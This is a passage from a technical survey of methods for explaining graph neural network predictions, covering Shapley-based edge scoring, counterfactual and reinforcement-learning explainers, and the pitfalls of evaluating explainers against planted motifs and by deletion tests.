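The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are edges, and a set $T$ of edges "wins" the model's output $f(G_T)$ on a graph with only those edges. Suppose we add the edges to an empty graph one by one and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. An edge's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

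$$\phi(e)=\sum_{T\subseteq E\setminus\{e\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|E|-|T|-1)!}{|E|!}\,\big[f(G_{T\cup\{e\}})-f(G_T)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in $T$ come before $e$. Toy B has only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit of the first edge | Credit of the second edge |
|---|---|---|
| First, second | 1 | 0 |
| Second, first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

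- The scores add up to $f(G)-f(\varnothing)$, the difference between the outputs on the full and the empty graph.
- Two edges that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- An edge that never changes the output gets 0.
- If the output is a sum of two functions, each edge's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

The last condition gives a shortcut for linear networks, whose output is a sum over walks. A walk contributes only if all its edges are present, so its distinct edges share its value equally. GOAt divides products similarly but also gives node features a share. Integrated gradients also gave 0.5 to each edge of Toy B, but they count repeated use. For the walk $c\to b\to c\to d$, they give two thirds of the value to edge $b$–$c$ and one third to $c$–$d$, while the Shapley value gives each edge half.

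A Shapley value doesn't show how edges depend on each other. Let Toy C be a model that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1)$ for a node with two red neighbours, so the output reaches 1 only when both edges are present. Whichever edge is added second now gets all the credit, and the average is again 0.5 each. The same pair of scores can therefore describe two edges that can replace each other or two edges that only have an effect together.

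### EdgeSHAPer

The sum in the formula has a term for every group of other edges. A molecule with 31 bonds has about 2.1 billion sets of bonds, so nobody computes the exact value by running the model on all of them. Sampling random orders takes much less computation. In Toy B, an edge's credit in a random order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05. The error depends on how much the credit varies between orders, and a larger graph does not by itself increase it.

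EdgeSHAPer applies this idea to GNNs. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2022), in *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions*, demonstrate it on a four-layer GCN that predicts whether a compound is active against the dopamine D2 receptor. For each edge $e$, the program works as follows:

1. Draw a random graph in which each edge is present with probability $p$. By default, $p$ is the density of the graph being explained, meaning the share of possible edges that exist.
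2. Put the edges in random order.
3. Build a graph that has all the edges before $e$, and has the edges after $e$ only if the random graph has them.
4. Run the model on this graph with $e$ and without it, and record the difference in the predicted probability.
5. Repeat $M$ times and average the differences.

Mastropietro and colleagues found 100 repetitions sufficient. The program stores each bond as two arcs and runs the model twice per repetition for each arc, so a molecule with 31 bonds needs 62 × 100 × 2 = 12,400 runs. This fits their estimate of 1 to 1.5 minutes per molecule. They note that scores vary slightly with the random seed. Two interchangeable edges will therefore usually get slightly different scores, and chance will decide which ranks higher.

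The random graph in step 1 makes the result differ slightly from the formula. In Toy B, the other red edge is sometimes present even when it comes later in the order, which lowers the expected score below 0.5. The effect is small for molecules, since a compound with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has a density of 0.07.

A larger problem is that the program lets users set a tolerated gap between the sum of the scores and the predicted probability, but Shapley values add up to that probability minus the output on the empty graph. In Toy A, the full graph has a probability of 0.88 and the empty one 0.5, so the exact scores total 0.38, and more sampling won't bring the total closer to 0.88. The check makes sense only if the model gives the class almost no probability when the bonds are missing.

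Unlike GNNExplainer, EdgeSHAPer separates bonds that raise the output from bonds that lower it. It also needs only the model's outputs, which *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* gives as a reason for using it on models that merge atoms into larger units, where integrated gradients and PGExplainer don't apply. Mastropietro (2024), in *Toward Explainable Biomedical Deep Learning*, warns that approximate Shapley values can mislead. His evidence comes from support vector machines, for which he developed an exact calculation, but nobody has one for GNNs in general.

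### Ligands and interactions in drug-binding models

Drug designers use GNNs to predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. The input graph has edges within the ligand, edges within the protein and interaction edges between the two. If a model has learned how binding works, its predictions should depend on the interaction edges. Earlier evidence suggested that such models instead memorise the ligands and proteins in their training data.

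In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) trained six GNN architectures on standard datasets. They used GCN, GAT, GIN, GraphSAGE, GINE (a variant of GIN that uses edge features) and GC-GNN (another convolutional design). For each test prediction, they took the 25 edges that EdgeSHAPer ranked highest and counted how many belonged to each part of the graph. They then did the same with GNNExplainer.

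Ligand edges made up, on average, 60% to 70% of the 25 edges with the highest EdgeSHAPer scores in five of the models, and 45% in GC-GNN. Protein edges averaged no more than 16% in any model. The shares of interaction edges below come from the supplementary table of *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, which also reports each model's root-mean-square error.

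| Model | EdgeSHAPer, low affinity | EdgeSHAPer, high affinity | GNNExplainer, low affinity | GNNExplainer, high affinity | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 20.2% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 53.2% | 1.276 |
| GAT | 16.8% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 1.225 |
| GIN | 16.8% | 30.0% | 24.1% | 22.2% | 1.372 |
| GINE | 28.0% | 27.2% | 18.5% | 29.4% | 1.404 |
| GraphSAGE | 19.5% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 35.0% | 1.234 |
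| GC-GNN | 33.7% | 51.6% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 1.353 |

Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the models relied strongly on memorised ligands but not on memorised proteins, and that some models gave more weight to interactions when predicting high affinities. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Sheds Light on How AI Predicts Compound Potency in Drug Development*, the researchers saw this tendency clearly in two models.

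Which two networks these are depends on the explainer. With EdgeSHAPer, they are GIN and GC-GNN, whose interaction shares rise by 13 and 18 percentage points. With GNNExplainer, they are GCN and GC-GNN, with rises of 28 and 17 points, while GIN's share falls slightly. The finding for GC-GNN is fairly secure because both methods support it. For the same GCN at high affinity, the interaction share is less than a quarter with one method and more than half with the other.

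The ligand shares also need a baseline, but the supplementary table doesn't give the composition of the graphs, which is needed to calculate one. If two thirds of a graph's edges lie within the ligand, about two thirds of 25 randomly chosen edges would too. Even a share well above the baseline would show only that the model relies on ligand structure. The model might have memorised particular ligands or learned general chemistry, for example that larger ligands tend to bind more tightly, and edge scores look the same in both cases.

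Using interactions also didn't make a model more accurate here. GC-GNN had a larger average error than GraphSAGE, which had the lowest interaction share by EdgeSHAPer's scores.

### Scoring subgraphs and flows

EdgeSHAPer averages over groups of edges scattered anywhere in the graph, including many that no chemist would recognise as a unit. SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, and it scores a whole subgraph as one player. It finds them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that spends most of its effort on promising moves:

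1. Start from the full graph as the root of a tree.
2. Remove one node to get a smaller connected subgraph, choosing moves that have led to high scores before or that the search has rarely tried.
3. Continue until the subgraph is no larger than a chosen limit.
4. Estimate the subgraph's Shapley value by sampling, with the nearby nodes outside it as the other players, and setting the features of absent nodes to zero.
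5. Pass the score back up the tree, repeat the search many times, and return the best subgraph within the limit.

In Toy B, the subgraph with the central node and either one of its two red neighbours scores 0.5, and the full graph scores 1. A search limited to two nodes therefore has to choose arbitrarily between two equally scored subgraphs, while a limit of three nodes returns the whole graph.

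The result is a set of nodes with one score for the whole set, so it doesn't rank edges. The subgraph includes every edge between two chosen nodes, whether or not the model uses it. Scoring these edges 1 and the rest 0 produces large groups of tied edges, and an AUROC computed from these scores is a poor measure of the subgraph's quality. A fair comparison with GNNExplainer has to use subgraphs of equal size.

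FlowX instead scores message flows, which are the walks of the earlier section. It removes messages from the computation graph in random order, and when a removal stops several flows at once, it divides the change in output equally among them. In the four-walk example, $a\to p\to v$ contributed 3 and $d\to p\to v$ contributed −1. If $p\to v$ is removed first, both flows stop together and get 1 each. If either of the other two messages is removed first, each flow gets its own value. The averages over all orders are 2.33 and −0.33, which have the right signs and the right total but understate the difference between the flows. FlowX then refines such estimates in a second, trained stage, and sums the flow scores if a user wants edge scores.

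### The fewest deletions that change the prediction

A bank customer whose account has been flagged may care more about what would have lifted the flag than about how much each transfer contributed to it. A counterfactual explanation provides a changed graph, as close as possible to the original, that gets a different prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) gives the usual objective, which adds a prediction loss to a weighted distance from the original graph. The paper also allows changes to node features.

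Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, use only deletions. Their method multiplies the adjacency matrix $A$ entry by entry with a perturbation matrix $P$, in which a 0 deletes an edge and a 1 keeps it. In simplified notation, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(P)=\mathbf 1[\hat y_P=\hat y]\,\log p_{\hat y}(P\odot A)+\beta\,d(A,\,P\odot A),$$

where $\hat y$ is the original class, $\hat y_P$ the class after the deletions, $p_{\hat y}$ the probability of the original class, and $d$ the number of deleted edges. While the class stays the same, the first term rewards any change that makes it less probable. Once the class flips, that term vanishes and only the distance remains, which favours restoring edges. Since gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones, the program optimises numbers between 0 and 1, rounds them to get an actual set of deletions, and keeps the smallest set that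 has flipped the class. GNNExplainer does nearly the reverse, deleting as much as it can while the prediction survives.

On three synthetic datasets, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for most predictions. The counterfactuals removed fewer than three edges on average, and at least 94% of the removed edges belonged to the planted patterns. The averages cover only the predictions that the search managed to flip, because the others get no explanation. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, adds that existing explainers were poorly suited to finding counterfactuals.

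The correct answer for Toy B is to delete both edges, but gradient descent may never find it. If both weights start above 0.5, their sum exceeds 1 and small changes don't affect the output, while the distance term pushes both weights up. Trying every single edge, then every pair, would find the answer quickly. A molecule with 31 bonds has 465 pairs and 4,495 triples, so this brute-force search is practical when most answers have fewer than three edges, and it guarantees the smallest deletion.

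Some predictions can't be flipped by deletion. If Toy B's node had no red neighbours, its output would be 0 whatever we deleted, and only a new edge to a red node could raise it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent move toward methods that add edges as well as delete them. *ATEX-CF*, presented at ICLR 2026, does both for node classification. It guides its search using the edges that an adversarial attack (a small change designed to make a model err) would add. In *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan points out that attacks and counterfactuals both aim to flip a prediction through targeted changes.

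An edge ranking can't include an added edge, because the original graph doesn't contain it. An added edge also needs a plausibility check. One that flips the class may reveal a model weakness that has little to do with the reasons for the original prediction, and *ATEX-CF* cautions that naive changes easily produce unrealistic graphs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Toys B and C get the same Shapley values, but every other question separates them.

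| Question | Toy B (either edge is enough) | Toy C (both edges needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each edge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when one edge goes | 0 | 1 |
| Output with one edge alone | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest set that keeps the output | Either edge | Both edges |
| Smallest deletion that changes the output | Both edges | Either edge |

In Toys B and C, the smallest deletion differs from the set of necessary edges, although people often describe counterfactual explanations as listing those edges. In Toy B, the smallest deletion contains both edges, although neither is necessary on its own. In Toy C, each edge is necessary, but the smallest deletion contains only one of them. A bank that uses a smallest deletion to tell a customer "this transfer caused the flag" could therefore be leaving out a second transfer that mattered just as much. Listing all the smallest deletions would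 avoid this but require more searching.

EdgeSHAPer's program can find both kinds of set. It adds edges one at a time from the top of the ranking until they preserve the predicted class on their own, or until removing them changes it. Each set is the smallest that follows the ranking, but a smaller one may exist that doesn't. In Toy B, the first set has one edge and the second has two, so a user can infer that either edge can replace the other.

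### Building an explanation edge by edge

Another approach scores each edge in light of those already chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, start with an empty set $S$ and define the effect of adding edge $e$ as

$$A(e\mid S)=p(\hat y\mid G)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid S\cup\{e\})}{p(\hat y\mid S)}.$$

In Toy A, adding the three red edges one at a time raises the probability of "more red than blue" from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The edges score 0.33, 0.16 and 0.07 in that order, although the model treats them identically. The score measures what an edge adds to those already included, rather than the edge's own contribution, so it suits someone who wants a short explanation without repetition.

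Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mutagenic molecule. One nitrogen–oxygen bond of a nitro group gives a probability of 0.72 by itself, and two give 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond gives 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raises this only to 0.35. They call the nitro bonds a coalition with more influence than its members. But whether the two bonds reinforce each other depends on the scale. If the empty graph had a probability of 0.5, the first bond would raise it by 0.22 and the second by 0.23, which is simple addition. In logits, the increases would be 0.94 and 2.00, which would indicate reinforcement.

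Trying every remaining edge at every step is slow, so their method, RC-Explainer, uses reinforcement learning to train a network to choose the next edge. The reward for each choice is its effect $A$, plus 1 if the set now yields the original class or minus 1 if it doesn't. The training objective, as written, credits each choice only with its immediate reward. This is a handicap in cases like Toy C, where the first edge has no effect until the second is added.

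RC-Explainer recovered more predictions from 10% of the edges than any baseline, by 13.59% on Mutagenicity and 25.51% on a set of Reddit threads. On graphs describing images, it matched Grad-CAM over the full range of sizes. The test measures how often the chosen edges alone yield the original class, which the reward also encourages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such small graphs are out of distribution and can make the estimated effects unreliable.

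### Averaging over altered graphs

In *CastX* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that effects measured on a single graph are too unstable. Their method starts from the full graph and removes edges one at a time. It also uses reinforcement learning, but its training objective includes later rewards as well as the immediate one. It averages each edge's effect over a "cohort" of copies of the same graph, each with a few edges randomly added or removed.

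This averaging helps with Toy B. If each copy lacks the other red edge with probability 0.1, removing the first edge lowers the output in a tenth of the copies, so its average effect is 0.1 instead of 0. However, this average describes graphs similar to the one in question rather than that graph itself.

Yu and colleagues then test whether each effect could be due to chance. They pool the outputs with and without the edge, shuffle them into two random halves many times, and count how often the halves differ by at least as much as the real groups. They keep the edge if this happens in fewer than 10% of shuffles. In one molecule, a carbon–carbon bond had an effect of 0.35 on the original graph but only 0.03 on average, with a p-value of 0.5, so the method dropped it. The method kept an oxygen–nitrogen bond with a p-value of 0.076, though the more common 5% threshold would have excluded it.

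These p-values need caution because the user decides how many copies to generate, and with enough copies even a tiny effect becomes significant. At a 10% threshold, about three of a molecule's 30 irrelevant bonds would be kept by chance. A high p-value is also weak evidence that an edge has no effect, especially since the shuffling doesn't account for which two outputs came from the same copy.

The measured benefit of the cohort is small. The area under the curve of recovered predictions was 0.95 on Mutagenicity, 0.55 on the Reddit threads and 0.92 on the image graphs, compared with 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90 for a version that used single-graph effects. The two papers differ much more in their results for RC-Explainer on the Reddit threads, where Yu and colleagues report 0.53 and Wang and colleagues had reported 0.901. Differences in the trained GNNs or the evaluation may explain this gap, but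 it makes comparisons between the two papers' figures unreliable.

### Removing whole groups

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, test edges in groups from the outset. Their method, SeeExplainer, appeared in July 2026 and has no parameters to train:

1. For a graph with $n$ nodes, choose the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most edges as centres, and assign every other node to a centre by searching outward. The resulting groups are called balls.
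2. Split a ball in two if the ratios of edges to nodes in the two halves add up to more than the ratio in the whole. Repeat until no ball splits.
3. Remove each ball, and each edge between balls, and record the drop in the logit.
4. Keep everything whose drop exceeds the average drop from removing a single edge.

The first two steps use only the shape of the graph. Whether a nitro group ends up in one ball therefore depends on that shape, and two distant edges that can replace each other will usually land in different balls.

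A group of edges can exceed the threshold simply because it contains several edges, although Chen and colleagues take a drop above the threshold as a sign that the edges in a ball reinforce each other. In Toy A, removing the three red edges lowers the logit by 3, while the average for a single edge is 0.33, even though the model just adds up the edges' separate contributions.

A better test would compare the effect of removing the edges together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone, but the result is easy to misread. If the joint removal has the larger effect, the edges are substitutes. In Toy B, for example, removing both edges lowers the output by 1, while removing either alone leaves it unchanged. When edges need each other, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, as in Toy C, where removing both lowers the output by 1 and the separate drops add up to 2.

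SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity, measured as $\mathrm{Fid}^+-\mathrm{Fid}^-$, on all ten datasets with both GIN and GCN. On Mutagenicity with a GIN it scored 78.6%, compared with 55.6% for EiG-Search, and the narrowest lead was 55.3% to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues averaged these scores over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. But SeeExplainer's fidelity varied by only about one part in a billion between levels, which implies that it returned the same subgraph at every level. Chen and colleagues present this as stability, but it also means that the comparison didn't control for explanation size, and larger explanations tend to score better on both parts of the measure. Without the sizes of SeeExplainer's subgraphs, its lead over EiG-Search is hard to interpret.

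### From an effect on the model to a claim about the world

Wang et al. and Yu et al. both describe their scores as causal. This is right in one sense, because deleting an edge from the input and rerunning the model is an experiment, and the change in output is an effect of the deletion. But the experiment is on the model, and a chemist usually wants to know about the molecule.

If a model recognises mutagenic compounds by a harmless bond that accompanies the nitro group, as in the first section's example, a faithful causal score for that bond must be high. Both papers count such bonds as errors because their correlation with mutagenicity is spurious. Relying on the bond is the model's mistake, and an explainer that left out the bond would conceal that mistake.

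An effect on the model supports a claim about chemistry only if the altered graph corresponds to something that could exist and the bond affects the prediction for the same reason it affects the real chemical property. Deleting one bond of a nitro group usually fails the first condition, since what remains isn't a stable compound. Accuracy on test data doesn't establish the second, because a model can predict well from a harmless bond as long as that bond keeps appearing with the harmful group. A laboratory test of a real compound that contains the bond or the group, but not both, is better evidence. Similarly, GC-GNN's high scores for interaction edges could suggest which contacts to alter in a binding experiment, but they don't show that those contacts hold the ligand in place.

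The step is easier to justify when the model itself makes the decision. If a bank flags accounts automatically, and deleting one transfer from the input would have removed the flag, then the flag depended on that transfer, even if the model detects fraud poorly. But the customer still can't infer what would happen if they avoided such transfers in future, because different behaviour would also change the account's balance, its other transfers and the features the bank computes from them.

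## Tests against planted edges

Most of the AUROC values given so far come from graphs with planted edges. These edges usually form a motif, a small fixed pattern such as a house or a cycle, and the evaluator checks whether an explainer scores them highest. Tortorella (2025) still describes this as the typical way to evaluate graph explainers. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* tabulates the criteria used in 19 earlier papers, 11 of which compared explanations with known answers.

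### Scoring one small graph

Suppose the motif is a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the edge $c$–$d$ joins it to a small tree. An explainer gives the seven edges these scores:

| Edge | Planted | Score | Comparisons won against the four other edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | Yes | 0.9 | 4 |
| $b$–$c$ | Yes | 0.7 | 3 |
| $a$–$c$ | Yes | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| $c$–$d$ | No | 0.8 | |
| $d$–$e$ | No | 0.4 | |
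| $d$–$f$ | No | 0.2 | |
| $f$–$g$ | No | 0.1 | |

Three planted edges and four others make 12 comparisons. The planted edge scores higher in 9 of them and ties in one, at 0.4, which counts as half, so the AUROC is $9.5/12\approx 0.79$. The edge $c$–$d$ causes most of the loss, but its score may not be a mistake, because in a GCN $c$–$d$ raises the degree of $c$ and so shrinks the messages inside the triangle, which can affect the prediction.

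With many graphs, an evaluator can average the AUROCs of the individual graphs or pool all the edges and compute one AUROC. The results can differ. Suppose two graphs each have one planted edge and one other edge. The planted edge scores 0.9 and the other 0.6 in the first graph, and they score 0.5 and 0.1 in the second. Each graph has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the second graph's planted edge ranks below the first graph's other edge.

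A high AUROC also means less in a large graph. With six planted edges among 1,000 and an AUROC of 0.95, a planted edge ranks below about 50 unplanted edges on average, and the six top-scoring edges may include none of the planted ones.

### How a faithful explanation can fail

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the trained model may use only some of the planted edges, or none of them. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they identified.

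A faithful explainer can get a low AUROC if the model treats one class as its default. In BA-2Motifs, every graph has either a house or a five-node cycle, so a model only needs to detect houses. Its logit for "house" might be $4h-2$, where $h$ is 1 if it finds a house and 0 otherwise. For a graph with a cycle, the logit is −2, and removing the cycle doesn't change it. A faithful explainer therefore gives every edge in that graph a score of 0, which results in an AUROC of 0.5. If the explainer has an AUROC of 1 on graphs with houses, its average over equal numbers of both classes is 0.75.

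In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN whose update steps are decision trees, so that a person can read its rules. On BA-2Motifs, it classified a graph as "cycle" if it found no house. This shows that the shortcut exists, but the GCNs and GINs that people usually explain are built differently and may not use it.

A model may also need only part of the motif. Müller and colleagues give the example of Tree-Cycles. Most nodes in its binary tree have one or three edges, while five of the six nodes in each attached cycle have two. A model can therefore recognise most cycle nodes by counting their edges, without checking that the cycle closes. For such a node, only two of the six planted edges matter. If a model uses a share $u$ of the planted edges, and a faithful explainer gives those edges positive scores and all others 0, then

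$$\mathrm{AUROC}=u+\tfrac12(1-u)=\tfrac12(1+u).$$

Here $u=1/3$, so an explainer that describes the model perfectly has an AUROC of 0.67.

The opposite error occurs when a trivial rule finds the motif. For example, a rule could score each edge in BA-Shapes only by its closeness to the top node of a house, without using the model. Suppose a bottom node joins the house to a base node with four further edges. Two house edges touch the top node, three are one step away and one is two steps away. The connecting edge is also two steps away, and the four base edges are three steps away. Every house edge therefore ranks above every non-house edge, apart from one tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

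Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines almost always beat more elaborate explainers on the original synthetic datasets. One such baseline is PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them. GATT's AUROC of about 0.96 on BA-Shapes is therefore weak evidence about attention.

A poorly trained GNN can also lower a faithful explainer's score. Suppose a model detects the motif in 40% of graphs and guesses between two classes in the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. Evaluators often explain only correct predictions, but 43% of this model's correct predictions are lucky guesses. If a faithful explainer has an AUROC of 1 when the model detects the motif and 0.5 when it guesses, its average over the correct predictions is 0.79.

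Finally, the architecture may force the model to use edges outside the answer key. In the red-and-blue task, a model that averages over neighbours can be just as accurate as one that adds them up, because the average and the sum have the same sign. For a node with five red neighbours and one grey one, the average is 0.83. Removing a red edge lowers it to 0.80, while removing the grey edge raises it to 1. The grey edge therefore has five times the effect of a red one, despite being irrelevant to the task. An explainer that ranks edges by the size of this effect would describe the model correctly but have an AUROC of 0 on this node.

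### Benchmarks with fewer shortcuts

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer still preferred tests with known answers to deletion tests. Deletion tests fail when either of two motifs is enough for the prediction, and they produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. To avoid the pitfalls, they designed three new benchmarks, which are Infection, the red-and-blue task (which they call negative evidence) and a task about communities of nodes. Their published code uses a four-layer network by default and a one-layer network for the red-and-blue task, and it repeats each experiment ten times.

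Infection makes the planted edges necessary for the label. If a node is three steps from the nearest infected node and only one shortest path connects them, deleting any edge of that path increases the true distance. A model must respond to that edge to label the node correctly in both the original and the altered graph.

Even so, the trivial-rule problem can return when methods are scored by AUROC. In the random graphs that He, Mishne and colleagues used, each node has about four incoming edges. Ignoring overlapping routes, there are 4, 16, 64 and 256 edges at successive steps back from the target. A three-step infection path uses one edge from each of the first three groups. Ranking all 340 edges by closeness to the target gives an AUROC of about 0.94, because most of them are farther away than the path. But the four edges to choose from at each step are equally close, so a rule based on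 closeness alone would find the whole path about once in 64 tries. The share of whole paths recovered, which He, Mishne and colleagues reported for their walk search, is therefore a stricter measure.

The model in the red-and-blue task is a single linear layer, so researchers can read each neighbour's contribution from the weights without assuming that the model learned the intended rule. The task also includes evidence against the prediction, which most motif datasets lack.

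Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer tested gradient-based methods and two graph-specific explainers, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, the second of which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the GNN's behaviour. Chaszczewicz reports that the gradient-based methods had mixed results, the graph-specific explainers did poorly, and no method mastered all three benchmarks. GNNExplainer did poorly on the red-and-blue task partly because it can't distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant edges. GATT, which did well on Infection, has the same limitation.

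Other datasets plant two motifs and vary how the label depends on them. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) uses 10,000 graphs in which the positive label requires both a house and a three-by-three grid, and another 10,000 in which either is enough. These are larger versions of Toys C and B. The answer key must be chosen carefully when either motif is enough. Suppose a graph contains both motifs and the key lists all 18 of their edges. An explainer that returns only the house, which has six edges, has an AUROC of 0.67, and one that returns only the grid, which has 12, has an AUROC of 0.83. Either motif is sufficient for the label, so the difference reflects only motif size.

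### Comparisons across datasets and architectures

Planted answers also made larger comparisons possible. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues were among the first to study how to evaluate GNN attribution. Müller and colleagues cite their work for its list of properties a good explanation method should have, such as faithfulness to the model.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) responded to the pitfalls in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*. Their resource, GraphXAI, includes ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid the shortcuts above. It produces many kinds of graphs with known explanations, including heterophilic graphs, where connected nodes tend to belong to different classes. They found that leading explainers failed when the correct explanation was large.

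That finding has two possible causes. Explainers may work poorly on large patterns, especially if they penalise explanation size, as GNNExplainer does. Alternatively, the model may recognise the motif from only part of it, which a large motif gives it more ways to do, and a faithful explainer would then leave out the rest. This can happen even when the generator makes the label depend on the whole motif, because a trained GNN may not use all of it.

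The best explainer in this comparison also depended on the data. Chaszczewicz reports that SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, while gradient-based methods did best on three real-world datasets that Agarwal and colleagues had modified so that each explanation was unique. Someone choosing a method for molecules from the synthetic results would therefore have picked SubgraphX over the gradient-based methods that did better on real data.

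Longa and colleagues extended the comparison by applying the same explainers to several GNN architectures. They built synthetic datasets along the lines that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had recommended. They first released the study in 2022 and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. According to Chaszczewicz's summary, the best method changed from one dataset to the next, and explainers that worked on some architectures failed on others. He, Mishne and colleagues add that GINs were substantially harder to explain than GCNs, on which researchers had tested most methods.

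A ranking of explainers obtained on GCNs may therefore not hold for a GIN, which matters to anyone choosing an explainer from a published table. The explainers may still describe GINs just as faithfully. In the example of the node with five red neighbours and one grey one, two models were equally accurate, one that adds and one that averages. Removing edges one at a time gives the exact effect of each edge in both models, but ranking the edges by the size of those effects gives an AUROC of 1 for the model that adds and 0 for the one that averages. A comparison across architectures thus combines differences in how well the explainers work with differences in how the models solve the task.

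In 2022, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that rankings of methods by known answers agreed closely with rankings by necessity and sufficiency, which is somewhat reassuring. But two of its three datasets were BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, where simple rules can find the motif or replace it.

### Molecules with known rationales

Synthetic motifs don't look much like the graphs that chemists work with. The usual molecular alternative, the Mutagenicity dataset, has less reliable ground truth. It marks the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as the explanation, but some compounds are mutagenic because of other parts of the molecule.

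*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) describes a benchmark of real molecules, with tasks where the reason for each label is known. The paper criticises earlier evaluations for relying on artificial data or simplified tasks and for using measures not directly linked to faithfulness. In its tests, existing methods also showed limitations on these molecules.

The advantage of such a task is clearest when the label follows from a definition. If a compound is positive exactly when it contains a benzene ring, we know which atoms and bonds justify the label. But in the Mutagenicity data, a chemist can only propose a reason for a compound's label.

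Even when the reason for a label is known, the model may base its prediction on something else. If benzene rings in the training set occur mostly alongside a certain side chain, the model might rely on the side chain. It might also recognise a ring from three of its six bonds, in which case the formula above gives a faithful explainer an AUROC of 0.75. Such coincidences are more likely in real molecules than in random graphs, because the parts of molecules tend to occur in regular combinations. B-XAIC improves the answer key and the realism of the graphs, but an evaluator still has to check what the model uses.

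### When a low score is the explainer's fault

*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark of GNN explanations, cautions that it isn't always clear whether a model used the known answer, so a low score can come from either the model or the explainer. The reply to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer is that planted edges remain informative if the evaluator can prove that the model needs them.

One proof uses pairs of graphs. Let $y(G)$ be the true label and $\hat y(G)$ the model's prediction. If deleting edge $e$ changes the true label and the model is right both times, then

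$$\hat y(G)=y(G)\neq y(G\setminus e)=\hat y(G\setminus e),$$

so the prediction depends on $e$. An explainer that claims to find necessary edges and gives $e$ a score of 0 has made a mistake.

Testing by deleting an edge works for Infection, because a random graph with one edge fewer is still an ordinary input for that task and its distances are still defined. It doesn't work for BA-2Motifs, where a house motif with a missing edge has no label. A dataset maker could fix this by adding damaged houses to the training data and labelling them "no house". A model that classifies both intact and damaged houses correctly can't rely on counting a few edges, because it has to detect when any edge of the house is missing.

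Another approach is to build a shortcut into the data and check whether explainers reveal it. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) created MixMotif, a dataset on which they can train either a clean GNN or a biased one. A good explainer should expose the bias. They report that PGExplainer produced spurious explanations, especially for the biased model, while their own method did better. They acknowledge that the exact correct explanation for the biased model is unknown, so the test can catch an explainer that fails to reveal the bias but can't show whether every edge's score is correct.

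Before blaming an explainer for a low AUROC, an evaluator should check the following:

1. The model is accurate on new graphs in every class, including graphs in which a planted edge is missing.
2. The predicted class isn't the model's default. Running the model on base graphs without any motif reveals this.
3. The model depends on the planted edges and not on the others, as its weights or paired graphs can establish.
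4. The answer key matches the explainer's question. A method that looks for one sufficient set shouldn't lose points for leaving out a second.
5. The explainer ran properly. A GNNExplainer mask that stopped before converging is a failure of the settings.

A high score needs a different check, because the explainer may be following a trivial rule. The evaluator can compare the score with that of a rule based on closeness, and with the score the same explainer gets on an untrained copy of the GNN. Chaszczewicz describes how Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of trained and untrained image models in 2018. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, while others produced much the same picture whether or not the network had been trained. Later researchers cautioned that the network's architecture can cause such similarities in particular tasks, so a failure doesn't prove that a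 method always ignores the learned weights.

PGExplainer gives all six edges in Toy A the same score, which yields an AUROC of 0.5. If the answer key consists of the red and blue edges, this failure passes all five checks and can be attributed to the explainer. The model adds up neighbours' features without error, inspecting its weights confirms that only the red and blue edges matter, and it has no default class because it has no bias term.

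## Tests that remove the highlighted edges

Real data, such as molecules or bank transfers, has no planted edges to check an attribution against. Evaluators usually rely on the deletion and keep-only tests instead, but the results depend on details that papers often leave out.

### Running the tests on real data

On the Mutagenicity molecules, a typical test runs as follows:

1. Record the probability the model gives to its predicted class for each test molecule.
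2. Score the bonds with each explainer, and highlight the same share of top-scoring bonds for all of them.
3. Delete the highlighted bonds, run the model again and record the drop in that probability.
4. Run the model on the highlighted bonds alone and record the drop again.
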